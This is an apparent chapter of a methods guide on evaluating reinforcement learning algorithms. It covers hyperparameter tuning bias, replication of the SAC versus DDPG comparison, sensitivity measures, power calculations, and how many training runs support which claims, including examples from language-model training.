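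Even when every algorithm gets the same number of tuning trials, authors choose better hyperparameter ranges for their own algorithm, because they know it best and have usually spent months on it. Patterson and colleagues compared DeepQ, a simple deep Q-learning agent, with a freely available DQN on Lunar Lander. DeepQ looked much better while DQN kept hyperparameters meant for another task. After they retuned DQN for Lunar Lander, it improved a great deal and DeepQ's apparent advantage disappeared. They suggest testing a baseline on tasks where its own authors showed that it does well, since those authors will have tuned it carefully.

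An author can also handicap the new method on purpose. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues, 2026) compares six variants of SAC, an algorithm for continuous control such as moving a robot's joints, with SAC itself. All the hyperparameter settings were drawn from a region centred on one tuned for SAC. A variant that wins under these conditions probably has a real advantage, but one that loses might have done better with settings from a different region.

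### SAC against DDPG on Half-Cheetah

The 2018 paper that introduced SAC compared it with older algorithms, including deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), and SAC clearly beat DDPG on Half-Cheetah. The conclusion changed when Patterson and colleagues tried to reproduce this result.

A replication followed the published description but trained each algorithm 30 times instead of the original five. SAC's average was lower than the published one, and its runs varied more. The replication also found a possible bug in software that connects DDPG to the simulator. The software could treat an episode that ran out of time as one that had really ended, which teaches the agent the wrong value for the last state. Nobody knows whether this affected the original DDPG results.

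The SAC code did several things that the paper didn't mention. Patterson and colleagues suspected one in particular, an exploration phase in which the agent acted completely at random for its first 10,000 steps. When they added this phase, SAC's average closely matched the published one, but its runs still varied more than the published ones.

**Selecting the best runs.** One of the code libraries could search over random seeds and keep the best. Patterson and colleagues tried this only to see whether it would reproduce the published plot, keeping the best five of 30 runs for each algorithm. The curves and shaded bands then came even closer to the original.

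This doesn't show that the original results came from selected runs. The shaded bands ran from the lowest run to the highest, and a band drawn that way widens as runs are added. For normally distributed scores, it is about 2.3 standard deviations wide with five runs and 4.1 with 30, so a plot of five unselected runs would also have had a narrower band. The experiment does show how much selection can distort a result, since the best five of 30 normally distributed runs average about 1.4 standard deviations above the true mean.

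**A tuned baseline.** Patterson and colleagues gave DDPG a simpler kind of exploration noise and hyperparameters that another group had published for the task. They ran both DDPG and SAC 30 times, with and without the random first phase. DDPG did far better than in the SAC paper. Without the random phase, it was competitive with SAC and probably better. The random phase helped both algorithms considerably, so giving it only to SAC would have biased the comparison in SAC's favor.

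These results come from one task, so they are weak evidence of which algorithm is better in general. One of the choices in the SAC paper was also excusable, because the advantage of the simpler noise was published only around the same time. That advantage may be small. In the cross-environment study, Patterson and colleagues compared the two kinds of noise in DDPG on 28 simulated control tasks and found no meaningful difference overall.

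### Tuning per game or once for all games

An author with several games can choose the best setting for each game separately or choose one setting for all of them. Suppose an algorithm has three settings and gets these normalised scores on two games:

| Setting | Game 1 | Game 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| *b* | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| *c* | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

When tuned separately for each game, the algorithm uses *a* on game 1 and *b* on game 2 and averages 0.95. The best single setting for both games is *c*, with which it averages 0.7.

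Adkins and colleagues define an algorithm's hyperparameter sensitivity as the difference between these two numbers:

Φ = (1/*M*) Σₘ maxₕ Γ(*m*, *h*) − maxₕ (1/*M*) Σₘ Γ(*m*, *h*)

Here *M* is the number of games and Γ(*m*, *h*) is the normalised score of setting *h* on game *m*. In the example, Φ is 0.25. They normalise the scores on each game so that the 5th percentile of the average scores observed on that game, across all algorithms and settings, becomes 0 and the 95th becomes 1.

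Adkins and colleagues used this sensitivity measure, Φ, on PPO and six variants that rescale some of the numbers PPO learns from. Researchers had recommended several of these variants partly because they were supposed to make tuning easier. Each version was trained with 625 settings, 200 times per setting on each of five simulated-robot tasks, for over 4.3 million runs in total. No variant both raised the tuned score and lowered Φ. The three that rescale the estimate of how much better an action was than average all raised the tuned score, but they also raised Φ, and for two of them Φ rose by more than the score. A paper that only reported scores tuned per task would have presented these two as improvements without showing the added sensitivity.

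Two algorithms with the same Φ can take different amounts of work to tune. Adkins and colleagues therefore also count the fewest hyperparameters that need tuning per task to reach 95% of the fully tuned score. For some PPO variants, the score levelled off after three hyperparameters were tuned, while for others it kept rising until all four were.

Φ depends on the chosen games and the spacing of the hyperparameter values, and adding easy games on which every setting does well lowers it. Adkins and colleagues also dropped settings that diverged in more than 10% of runs and, for the remaining settings, averaged only the runs that did not diverge, so an algorithm that occasionally fails looks better than it should.

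With few runs, maximisation bias also inflates Φ. Suppose ten settings perform identically on five games, and each setting has five runs per game with a standard deviation of 10. Tuning per game then overstates the score by 6.9 points on average, but tuning once for all games overstates it by only 3.1, because averaging over the games reduces the noise. The measured sensitivity would average 3.8 points when the true value is zero. The bias is small with 200 runs per setting, but most papers have far fewer.

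Kleuker and colleagues point out that an algorithm with low scores everywhere gets a low Φ because its scores can't drop much, so they divide Φ by the tuned score. On seven continuous-control tasks, this ratio was 0.14 for their best variant of SAC, 0.18 for SAC and 0.38 for PPO. PPO's ratio might be lower with a search region chosen for PPO.

### Why one setting can be easier to choose

Choosing a setting per game takes many runs, because each choice relies on that game's runs alone. Patterson and colleagues measured how often per-game tuning leads to wrong conclusions. They trained four algorithms 250 times with every setting on six small tasks and treated the results as the truth. They then drew smaller samples from these runs to simulate 10,000 papers that tuned per task. With three runs per setting, the ranking of the algorithms was wrong in 54% of the simulated papers on Cliff World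 and 47% on Acrobot. With 30 runs, it was still wrong in 14% on Cliff World and 22% on Acrobot.

Their alternative, the cross-environment benchmark, has four steps:

1. Train every setting a few times on every task.
2. Convert each score to the share of all scores on that task, from every algorithm and setting, that it beats.
3. Choose the one setting with the highest average over the tasks.
4. Train that setting many more times on every task and report those runs.

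With only three runs per setting in the first step, all 10,000 simulated papers had the correct overall ranking. Their results for individual tasks were less consistent, so this method doesn't help an author who wants to make a claim about one game.

The benchmark also revealed failures that tuning per task had hidden. DeepQ looked reliable on Cliff World and Lunar Lander when it had a separate setting for each, but it did worse than random play on both when it had to use one setting for all six tasks.

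Tuning on a few games and using the resulting hyperparameters on every game takes less compute. The original proposal for Atari did this, with five games set aside for tuning. Patterson and colleagues tested this approach by tuning on two of the six tasks, chosen at random. Even with 100 runs per setting, the ranking of the algorithms changed a great deal depending on which two tasks they used.

### Whether the best setting carries over

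Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, varied 12 hyperparameters of two algorithms, DER and a version of DrQ, on 26 Atari games with five runs per setting. They trained agents for 400,000 frames (the Atari 100k benchmark) and for 40 million frames, about 108,000 runs in total.

To summarise the results, they introduced a consistency score. For one hyperparameter, it works like this:

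1. In each situation, such as each game, rank the hyperparameter's values by final score. Values whose ranges (the mean plus or minus one standard deviation) overlap share an average rank.
2. For each value, subtract its lowest rank from its highest rank across the situations, and divide by the number of values minus one.
3. Average the results over the values.

A score of 0 means the ranking never changes, and a high score means the hyperparameter probably needs retuning. If three batch sizes rank 1, 2, 3 on one game and 3, 2, 1 on another, the rank differences are 2, 0 and 2. Dividing these by two gives 1, 0 and 1, which average to a score of 0.67.

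Good values mostly carried over between the two algorithms, which is plausible because both descend from DQN, but they mostly didn't carry over between training lengths. One of the hyperparameters that most needed retuning when the training length changed was Adam's epsilon, a tiny constant that mainly prevents division by numbers close to zero.

The scores were highest when Obando-Ceron and colleagues compared games. This is partly because of how they calculate the score, since the difference between the highest and lowest rank over 26 games can't be smaller than the difference over any two of them. But there were also large reversals between individual games, such as Kangaroo and Gopher, where the batch sizes ranked in nearly opposite orders.

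Hyperparameters tuned for one training length can work poorly at another, and DER is an example. The paper that introduced the Atari 100k benchmark presented a new algorithm, SiMPLe, that beat Rainbow after 100,000 decisions, but Rainbow's hyperparameters came from training runs 500 times as long. Another group retuned Rainbow for short training, and the retuned version, Data-Efficient Rainbow (DER), beat SiMPLe.

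### 160,000 training runs

Omi and colleagues trained 162,864 agents with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, including Atari games, robots and navigation tasks. These algorithms learn from recordings of earlier play without acting in the game. For agents that do act, changing a hyperparameter also changes the training data, so these results may not apply to them directly.

They tried up to 200 settings for each algorithm on each dataset. Results varied more between settings than between random seeds in 92% of the 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset, and in 83% after they removed outliers. Among the best quarter of settings, the two sources of variation were about equal. An author who runs five seeds of one untested setting has therefore usually measured the smaller source of uncertainty, and more seeds won't make up for a poor setting.

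One to three hyperparameters usually accounted for most of the effect on performance. On Atari, the learning rate mattered most for every algorithm. On the robot and navigation tasks, the most important hyperparameter differed between algorithms, and often between datasets for the same algorithm. It was the discount factor for one algorithm and network size for another. An author who tunes only the learning rate can therefore miss the hyperparameter that matters most.

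Omi and colleagues measured importance by how steadily the score rose or fell with the hyperparameter's value. If the best value is in the middle of the range, as on a typical sensitivity curve, the rise and fall cancel out and the hyperparameter looks unimportant. Their importance rankings are therefore a first guide, and a sensitivity curve is a better check.

To see whether good hyperparameter settings transfer, Omi and colleagues took the best tenth of each algorithm's settings on some datasets and used the median value of each hyperparameter as the new default. They then tested these defaults on 25 environments not used in the calculation.

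| Setting | Interquartile mean | Optimality gap (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Software library's defaults | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Defaults from other environments | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Tuned on each environment | 0.93 | 0.27 |

The new defaults recovered about half of the benefit of full tuning without any trials on the new environment. The rest depended on hyperparameter values that differed between environments. Obando-Ceron and colleagues had found that rankings of these values change between games, but a value can do fairly well on most games without being the best on any.

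On 49 datasets, Omi and colleagues compared agents they had tuned with agents trained using the original code and recommended hyperparameters. With the recommended hyperparameters, the algorithm BCQ beat IQL. After tuning, IQL did better than BCQ on both the interquartile mean and the optimality gap.

On the robot and navigation tasks, the best score found rose quickly over the first 25 to 50 trials and slowly after that, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to stabilize. A search can therefore find a good setting for every algorithm and still rank them incorrectly. On Atari, the ranking was mostly stable after 10 to 25 trials, while scores kept rising. Omi and colleagues suggest 25 to 50 trials as a practical compromise.

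### Including the choice of setting in the score

Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, reject tuning hyperparameters first and reporting results afterwards. They imagine an algorithm that treats every weight of its network as a hyperparameter. All the learning would then happen during tuning, and the reported runs would look perfect. Real algorithms gain the same advantage to a lesser extent, because tuning sets how much they explore or how fast they learn on a particular game.

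"Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms" (Jordan et al., 2020) tests only complete algorithms, which need no hyperparameters from the user. A complete algorithm either adapts its hyperparameters during training or comes with a rule for drawing them at random. With such a rule, every run uses a new random seed and a newly drawn setting, so the distribution of scores reflects variation from both. An algorithm that works only in a narrow range of settings gets many bad runs, all of which count toward its results.

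Jordan and colleagues tested 11 algorithms this way on 15 small tasks, with 10,000 runs of each algorithm on each task. Nearly all the algorithms did well in their best runs. They differed mainly in how often they did well and how often they diverged. An algorithm's overall score reflects the share of other runs that it beats. Two algorithms that adjust their own learning rate scored 0.46 and 0.44, the next best scored 0.16, and PPO came last with 0.05.

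PPO's low score depends on the ranges from which Jordan and colleagues drew its hyperparameters, and narrower ranges around known good values would probably have raised it. Adkins and colleagues also object that practitioners don't pick settings at random. But the method suits someone who must use an algorithm on a new problem without tuning it, such as an engineer who can't test even a few settings on a working data centre's cooling system. Patterson and colleagues regard the problem of choosing settings in such cases as unsolved.

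Kleuker and colleagues hold out one task, choose the setting that does best across the others, and test it on the held-out task. They repeat this for every task. On continuous-control tasks, their best SAC variant kept about 75% of its tuned score, while PPO lost more than half.

### How to label tuned scores

Scores from these procedures aren't comparable with one another, so each table or plot should state which one produced it.

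| Label | How the author chose the setting | What the score can support |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned per game | Separately for each reported game | What the algorithm can reach on that game after a search of the stated size |
| One setting, tuned on all reported games | Highest average over those games | How well a single setting can serve this set of games |
| One setting, tuned on other games | On named games that the results leave out | What to expect on a similar game without tuning |
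| Default setting | Copied from a software library or an earlier paper | How that software performs as supplied |
| Sampled setting | New random draw for every run, from stated ranges | What a user who can't tune is likely to get |

Tuning hyperparameters on all the reported games benefits the scores on those games, so a paper shouldn't present them as results on unseen games. If an author tuned on five games and reports all 57, the table should mark the five.

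A full label for a per-game result might read, "Tuned per game: 30 settings, 5 runs each, highest mean over the last 10% of training; scores are from 20 new runs of the chosen setting." A reader can then work out that the author trained 150 agents on each game before the reported runs. Patterson and colleagues advise against per-game tuning in most papers. When an author does use it, every algorithm in the table needs to be tuned the same way, because a new method tuned on each game will usually beat an old one that used a single setting throughout.

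## How many runs are enough, and what to claim with fewer

After authors fix an algorithm's settings, they have to choose how many final runs to do. The number depends on how much scores vary between runs and on the smallest difference worth detecting.

### The power calculation

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a true difference of a given size. Suppose two algorithms get *n* runs each, their scores have a standard deviation of σ, and their true means differ by Δ. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*). A two-sided test at the 0.05 level needs an observed difference of at least 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly that large, the observed one would fall short half the time. For the test to succeed 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting Δ equal to (1.96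 + 0.84) × σ√(2/*n*) and solving for *n* gives

*n* = 2 (*z* for significance + *z* for power)² σ² / Δ²

With these two values of *z*, *n* is about 15.7 × σ²/Δ². Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. If the two algorithms have different standard deviations, σ_A² + σ_B² replaces 2σ².

The formula treats σ as known, but Welch's test estimates it, so the test needs slightly more runs: 17 instead of 16 for a difference of one standard deviation, and 6 instead of 4 for two. *How Many Random Seeds?* avoids this error by calculating power from the t-distribution. Both calculations assume that runs are independent and scores are roughly normal.

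In the earlier ten-run example, algorithms A and B differed by 7 points, with standard deviations of 2.8 and 27.5. Detecting a true difference of that size would take about 120 runs of each. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from B, so dividing the runs in proportion to the standard deviations, with about 14 runs of A and 133 of B, gives the same power with roughly 100 fewer runs in total.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applies the formula to reinforcement learning for language models, where the score is usually the share of questions answered correctly. The scores of Verma's runs had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points.

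| True gain | Runs of each method for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 |
| 3 points | 44 |
| 2 points | 99 |

Researchers often publish gains of 2 points from one or three runs. Verma warns that σ in the formula must be the standard deviation between complete training runs. Using the fluctuation between checkpoints of one run, or the uncertainty from a limited set of test questions, as σ gives a meaningless answer.

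Too few runs can also exaggerate a real gain. Suppose the true gain is 5 points, the standard deviation is 5, and each method gets five runs. If the observed standard deviation is also 5, the observed gain has to be at least 7.3 points to be significant, so any significant gain would overstate the true one.

### Estimating the spread

Researchers can estimate σ from a small pilot. *How Many Random Seeds?* does this for two variants of a robot-control algorithm on HalfCheetah. Five pilot runs of each gave standard deviations of 1,341 and 990 and a difference of 1,382 points. With five runs of each, the test would miss a true difference of that size 51% of the time, and with ten runs, 19% of the time. Ten runs of each then gave p = 0.0037. The power calculation uses a one-sided test, which checks for a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test would need about 13 runs of each for a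 similar miss rate.

A small pilot tends to underestimate the spread, which makes the main experiment too small. Suppose the true standard deviation is 1 and the difference to detect is 0.9. With these values, the calculation gives 17 runs. A pilot of five runs can easily estimate the standard deviation as 0.6, which reduces the result to 7 runs, too few to detect the difference even half the time. *How Many Random Seeds?* therefore recommends at least 20 pilot runs and a main experiment larger than the calculation requires.

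Twenty pilot runs are more than most papers use for their final results. Researchers can do fewer if an earlier paper published every run of the same algorithm on the same game. They should set Δ to the smallest difference that would matter to them rather than the difference measured in a pilot, which is as noisy as any other result from a few runs.

The number of runs has to be fixed before the results start coming in. An author who adds runs in batches and stops as soon as the test is significant has several chances to get a false positive. With five equal batches and a test at the 0.05 level after each, two identical algorithms will appear to differ about 14% of the time.

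### How fast intervals narrow

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of extra runs in *CRAX*, a set of simulated robot tasks in which an agent has to collect reward while limiting a cost, such as touching hazards. They trained eight algorithms 20 times each on eight tasks. Averaged over the tasks and algorithms, the distance from the mean to each end of the 95% confidence interval was about 90% of the mean with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five.

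They conclude that runs beyond the fifth add little on most tasks, and they use ten for their main results. But whether five are enough depends on the comparison. If each algorithm's five-run interval is ±22% of its average, the two averages have to differ by about a quarter before Welch's interval for the difference excludes zero. By the t formula, ten runs would narrow the ±22% to about ±13%.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. With ten runs, the figure was around 5% on two navigation tasks but around 30% on three others, where agents occasionally failed to learn anything useful. On two tasks, Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20 because the first three happened to score alike. A reader who saw only those three scores could not have known that the interval was too narrow. DQN's rare failures on PuddleWorld caused the same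 problem with ten runs.

### Thirty-seven million runs

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, asked how many runs it takes to rank several algorithms reliably over a set of tasks. They tested eight of the complete algorithms from the 2020 study described under hyperparameters on 14 small environments, including Mountain Car, balancing a pole on a cart, three pinball games and several gridworlds. They ran every algorithm about 334,000 times on every environment, about 37 million runs in all, and treated the results as the truth. They then simulated 1,000 experiments at each of six sizes, from 10 to 1,000 runs per algorithm and environment, by drawing from those results with replacement.

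Each simulated experiment produced one aggregate score per algorithm. They rescaled scores relative to a baseline algorithm:

normalised score = (score − lowest possible score) / (baseline's average score − lowest possible score)

Each of the eight algorithms served as the baseline in turn, so that no single choice of baseline could favour one algorithm. The aggregate was a weighted mean over environments and baselines. Jordan and colleagues preferred the mean to the interquartile mean because they wanted bad runs to count.

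They compared two ways of setting the weights. Uniform weights treat every environment and baseline equally. Adversarial weights come from an imaginary game in which one player picks algorithms and an opponent picks the weights that make them look worst, so that no algorithm can rank first just because the weights suit it. They used percentile bootstrap intervals and widened them to allow for 8 × 14 = 112 comparisons, which raises each interval's confidence level from 95% to about 99.96%.

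With 100 runs, the average interval was 0.150 wide under uniform weights and 0.183 under adversarial weights. Most aggregate scores lie between 0 and 1, and many algorithms' scores differ by less than these widths.

**Failure rate.** An experiment failed if any of its eight intervals missed the true score, and the target was for at most 5% of experiments to fail. Under adversarial weights, the intervals met the target with more than ten runs, mainly because they were so wide. For uniform weights, Jordan and colleagues give a threshold above 100 runs in their text but 50 in a plot caption, which assigns 100 to a third scheme that sets only the environment weights adversarially. The caption matches the names of the schemes more closely, so 50 is probably right for uniform weights. They generally recommend at least 100 runs.

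They also counted ties, meaning algorithms whose intervals overlapped that of the top-ranked one. Identifying the winner often took hundreds or thousands of runs, and under adversarial weights it could take 1,000 or more unless one algorithm was best in every environment. Adding environments reduced the uncertainty, and so did removing algorithms, except when the best two were close.

This way of counting ties is strict. If two algorithms are equally variable, their 99.96% intervals stop overlapping only when the gap between their averages is about 2.5 times the gap needed for significance in a single test at the 0.05 level. A paper that compares one new algorithm with one baseline needs far fewer runs than these counts suggest.

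### Why ten runs seemed to suffice on Atari 100k

Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were accurate from about ten runs per game. Their test and the simulation by Jordan and colleagues checked different things, so the results may not conflict, although they seem to.

| | Agarwal and colleagues | Jordan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the scores | Median or interquartile mean | Mean |
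| Scale | Fixed random and human scores | Other algorithms' averages, estimated from the same runs |
| Intervals that have to be right | One at a time | All eight at once |
| Environments | 26 Atari games | 14 small tasks |

The choice of summary statistic probably matters a lot, because ten runs may miss the rare bad scores, which affect the mean far more than the interquartile mean. Normalising the scores also adds noise, because an unlucky set of baseline runs changes all of them.

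Requiring eight correct intervals at once is also harder. Raising the confidence level should compensate, but a percentile bootstrap interval for an ordinary average on one environment can't extend below the lowest observed run or above the highest. If all ten runs miss the bad scores, a higher confidence level can't account for them. The two simulations differ in all these ways, so comparing them can't establish which difference matters most.

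Ten runs per game can therefore be enough for an interval around one algorithm's interquartile mean over 26 games, but they are not enough to rank eight algorithms by their means. Neither result shows that ten runs are enough for a claim about a single game.

### What to do when runs cost too much

At roughly four GPU-days per run, training one algorithm 100 times on each of 57 Atari games would take more than 60 years on one GPU. Researchers have proposed several ways to avoid this.

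Agarwal and colleagues pool results across games, which is the best use of a small number of runs if the claim is about the whole suite rather than particular games.

Patterson and colleagues prefer a smaller experiment done properly. A researcher with enough compute for 300 short runs can run two algorithms 50 times each on three small environments and make a separate claim about each environment. However, a result on Mountain Car may not hold on Atari.

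Jordan and colleagues propose asking why a method works, which they call scientific testing. They surveyed the reinforcement learning papers from NeurIPS 2022, a large machine learning conference. Of the 144 papers that were not mainly theoretical, 131 (91%) compared performance on benchmarks, but only 51 (35%) included an experiment to explain how an algorithm works.

Their own example concerns exploration. An agent moves through a grid of four rooms, where a goal ten steps away pays 5 points and one 17 steps away pays 10. One exploration method adds a bonus to the reward for unfamiliar actions:

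reward with bonus = reward + β / √(number of times the agent has taken this action in this position)

The other method starts each episode in a position the agent has rarely visited. Jordan and colleagues tested three predictions, with 100 runs per condition.

- A larger β should make the agent's behaviour more varied. It did, though the effect faded during training. With β = 5 the agent practically ignored the real rewards until the bonus had shrunk, and when β was too small it tended to settle for the nearby goal.
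- Restarting in rarely visited positions should lead the agent to spend more time in the far room than the bonus alone does. This held for both values of β they tried and for every level of randomness in the agent's movement.
- Exploration should improve the agent's decisions everywhere, including in positions it seldom reaches. Restarts did this best, but no method came close to the best possible play from every position. Jordan and colleagues suspect that their fixed learning rate was partly responsible, and leave that for another experiment.

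A benchmark table would have shown only which method scored higher with one value of β. A designer can act on these results, for example by adjusting β automatically. However, they come from one tiny environment, and the experiment still used 100 runs per condition, so studying this kind of question still requires repeated runs.

When researchers can do only one run, Jordan and colleagues suggest freezing the agent partway through training. The researcher briefly switches to a different exploration method, measures the effect, restores the agent to its earlier state and tries the next method. The result applies to one agent at one stage of its training, but it can show what a change does without dozens of full runs. They would still use benchmarks to check that an idea works outside a controlled experiment, but would make weaker claims from those results.

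Castro also wants more research on understanding, but he would keep using Atari for it, even though many researchers consider the games exhausted because agents beat the human reference after only two hours of play. He argues that the aim is to develop methods that work on new problems, not superhuman players of old video games, and that most successful applications so far have needed a team of experts. Chasing scores encourages researchers to fit their methods to the benchmark and makes explanatory work harder to publish.

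His own tests of frame skipping and lost lives used five runs per game. Five runs can be enough to detect effects that large, but they would be far too few to distinguish two similar algorithms.

Faster runs also help. Tomilin and colleagues moved the whole simulation onto a GPU, and estimate that their evaluation took two weeks on one GPU and would have taken close to a year on an older benchmark. The speed also makes wide hyperparameter searches practical. On one task, changing a single PPO setting from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the scores of three algorithms from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put them ahead of the previous leader.

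### Language-model training

Papers on training language models often report between one and five runs, and the spread between runs can be large. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, 2026) trained models to reason in Greek. They first used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written examples. They ran one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values of the added weights and the order of the data. Accuracy was 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or training method they had measured, and they withdrew several conclusions they had already written down.

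The standard deviation of those three scores is 4.4 points. With a target power of 90%, the formula gives about 11 runs per method for Kirouane and Petrocheilos's largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. They could not do that many runs in either case. Three runs also give only a rough estimate of σ, which they acknowledge with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points. Across that interval, the number of runs needed for the 6.3-point effect ranges from 3 to about 400. The low score might also be an occasional failure, but one failure in three runs is consistent with a failure rate anywhere from 6% to 79%.

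Other measurements varied little across the three runs. The median length of their reasoning ranged from 132 to 152 words. Every fine-tuned model reasoned in Greek at least 97% of the time, while the original model did so in none of 1,000 passages. An effect that large needs very few runs to establish, so one paper can have enough runs for one claim and far too few for another.

The researchers later used reinforcement learning to reduce the share of the model's answers that lacked the requested final line, and it fell from 24% to 2.5%. A control trained with random rewards stayed at the starting level, which is good evidence that the reward caused the drop. But all the reinforcement learning runs shared one seed, so the size of the improvement could change if someone repeated the training.

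Ma, Liang and colleagues (*SD-Search*, 2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model to answer questions using a search engine. They ran their method and two others five times each. The scores below are the share of answers that were exactly correct, averaged over seven sets of questions. The Welch intervals are calculated from the published means and standard deviations.

| Method | Mean of five runs | Standard deviation | SD-Search's lead (95% interval) |
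|---|---|---|---|
| SD-Search | 0.428 | 0.008 | |
| AutoRefine | 0.404 | 0.008 | 0.024 (0.012 to 0.036) |
| Thinker | 0.429 | 0.007 | −0.001 (−0.012 to 0.010) |

Ma and colleagues call SD-Search's lead over AutoRefine "consistent" but don't claim statistical significance, because they consider five runs a modest sample. Their caution is reasonable, but the lead is three standard deviations and Welch's test gives p ≈ 0.002. The results also support a claim that SD-Search and Thinker perform within about a point of each other. On Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions, the runs varied about three times as much, and SD-Search could be anywhere from five points behind Thinker to nearly two ahead.

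The standard deviation was 0.8 points for SD-Search and about 5 for Verma's runs, so detecting a 2-point gain would take about 4 runs for SD-Search and 99 for Verma's. No standard number of runs can suit both, and a standard deviation from someone else's project is a poor substitute for measuring your own.

### What each number of runs supports

A single run can show that something is possible, such as a program learning to finish a game no program had finished before. It can also support a measurement that involves no new training. Verma used one run to report the performance of a technique for generating text faster, because the result was steady over many prompts and several settings. That reasoning doesn't apply to training, and Verma retracted an earlier claim about model quality that was based on one run.

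The table gives the smallest difference, in standard deviations, that Welch's test detects 80% of the time. The next column gives the highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence if no runs failed. The wording assumes a single game chosen in advance.

| Runs of each algorithm | Smallest detectable difference | Possible failure rate | Wording the runs can support |
|---|---|---|---|
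| 1 | None | 95% | "One run reached 70." |
| 3 | 3.1 | 63% | "The three runs scored 68, 70 and 72." No ranking unless the gap is enormous. |
| 5 | 2.0 | 45% | "B scored higher in these runs", with every score and an interval. "B is better" only for a very large gap. |
| 10 | 1.3 | 26% | "B's mean is higher by 12 points (95% interval 4 to 20)." |
| 30 | 0.74 | 10% | The same for moderate differences, and "B learned the game in 30 of 30 runs." |
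| 100 | 0.40 | 3% | Small differences, and a fairly precise failure rate. |

With few runs, an interval that excludes zero still counts as evidence. If the interval includes zero, the paper can say "we could not tell". Verma's guide calls a 5-point gain "suggestive" with three runs and "defensible" with 16. The caption beneath it uses "defensible" for three runs, but with that many a test would detect the gain only about 15% of the time. Jordan and colleagues ask authors with few runs to soften their claims about rankings and present the scores as examples of what can happen.

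A paper that makes separate claims about many games needs more runs than the table lists. With a Bonferroni correction for 57 games, detecting a difference of one standard deviation on a given game takes about 35 runs of each algorithm instead of 16. Comparing two algorithms on all 57 games then takes nearly 4,000 runs.
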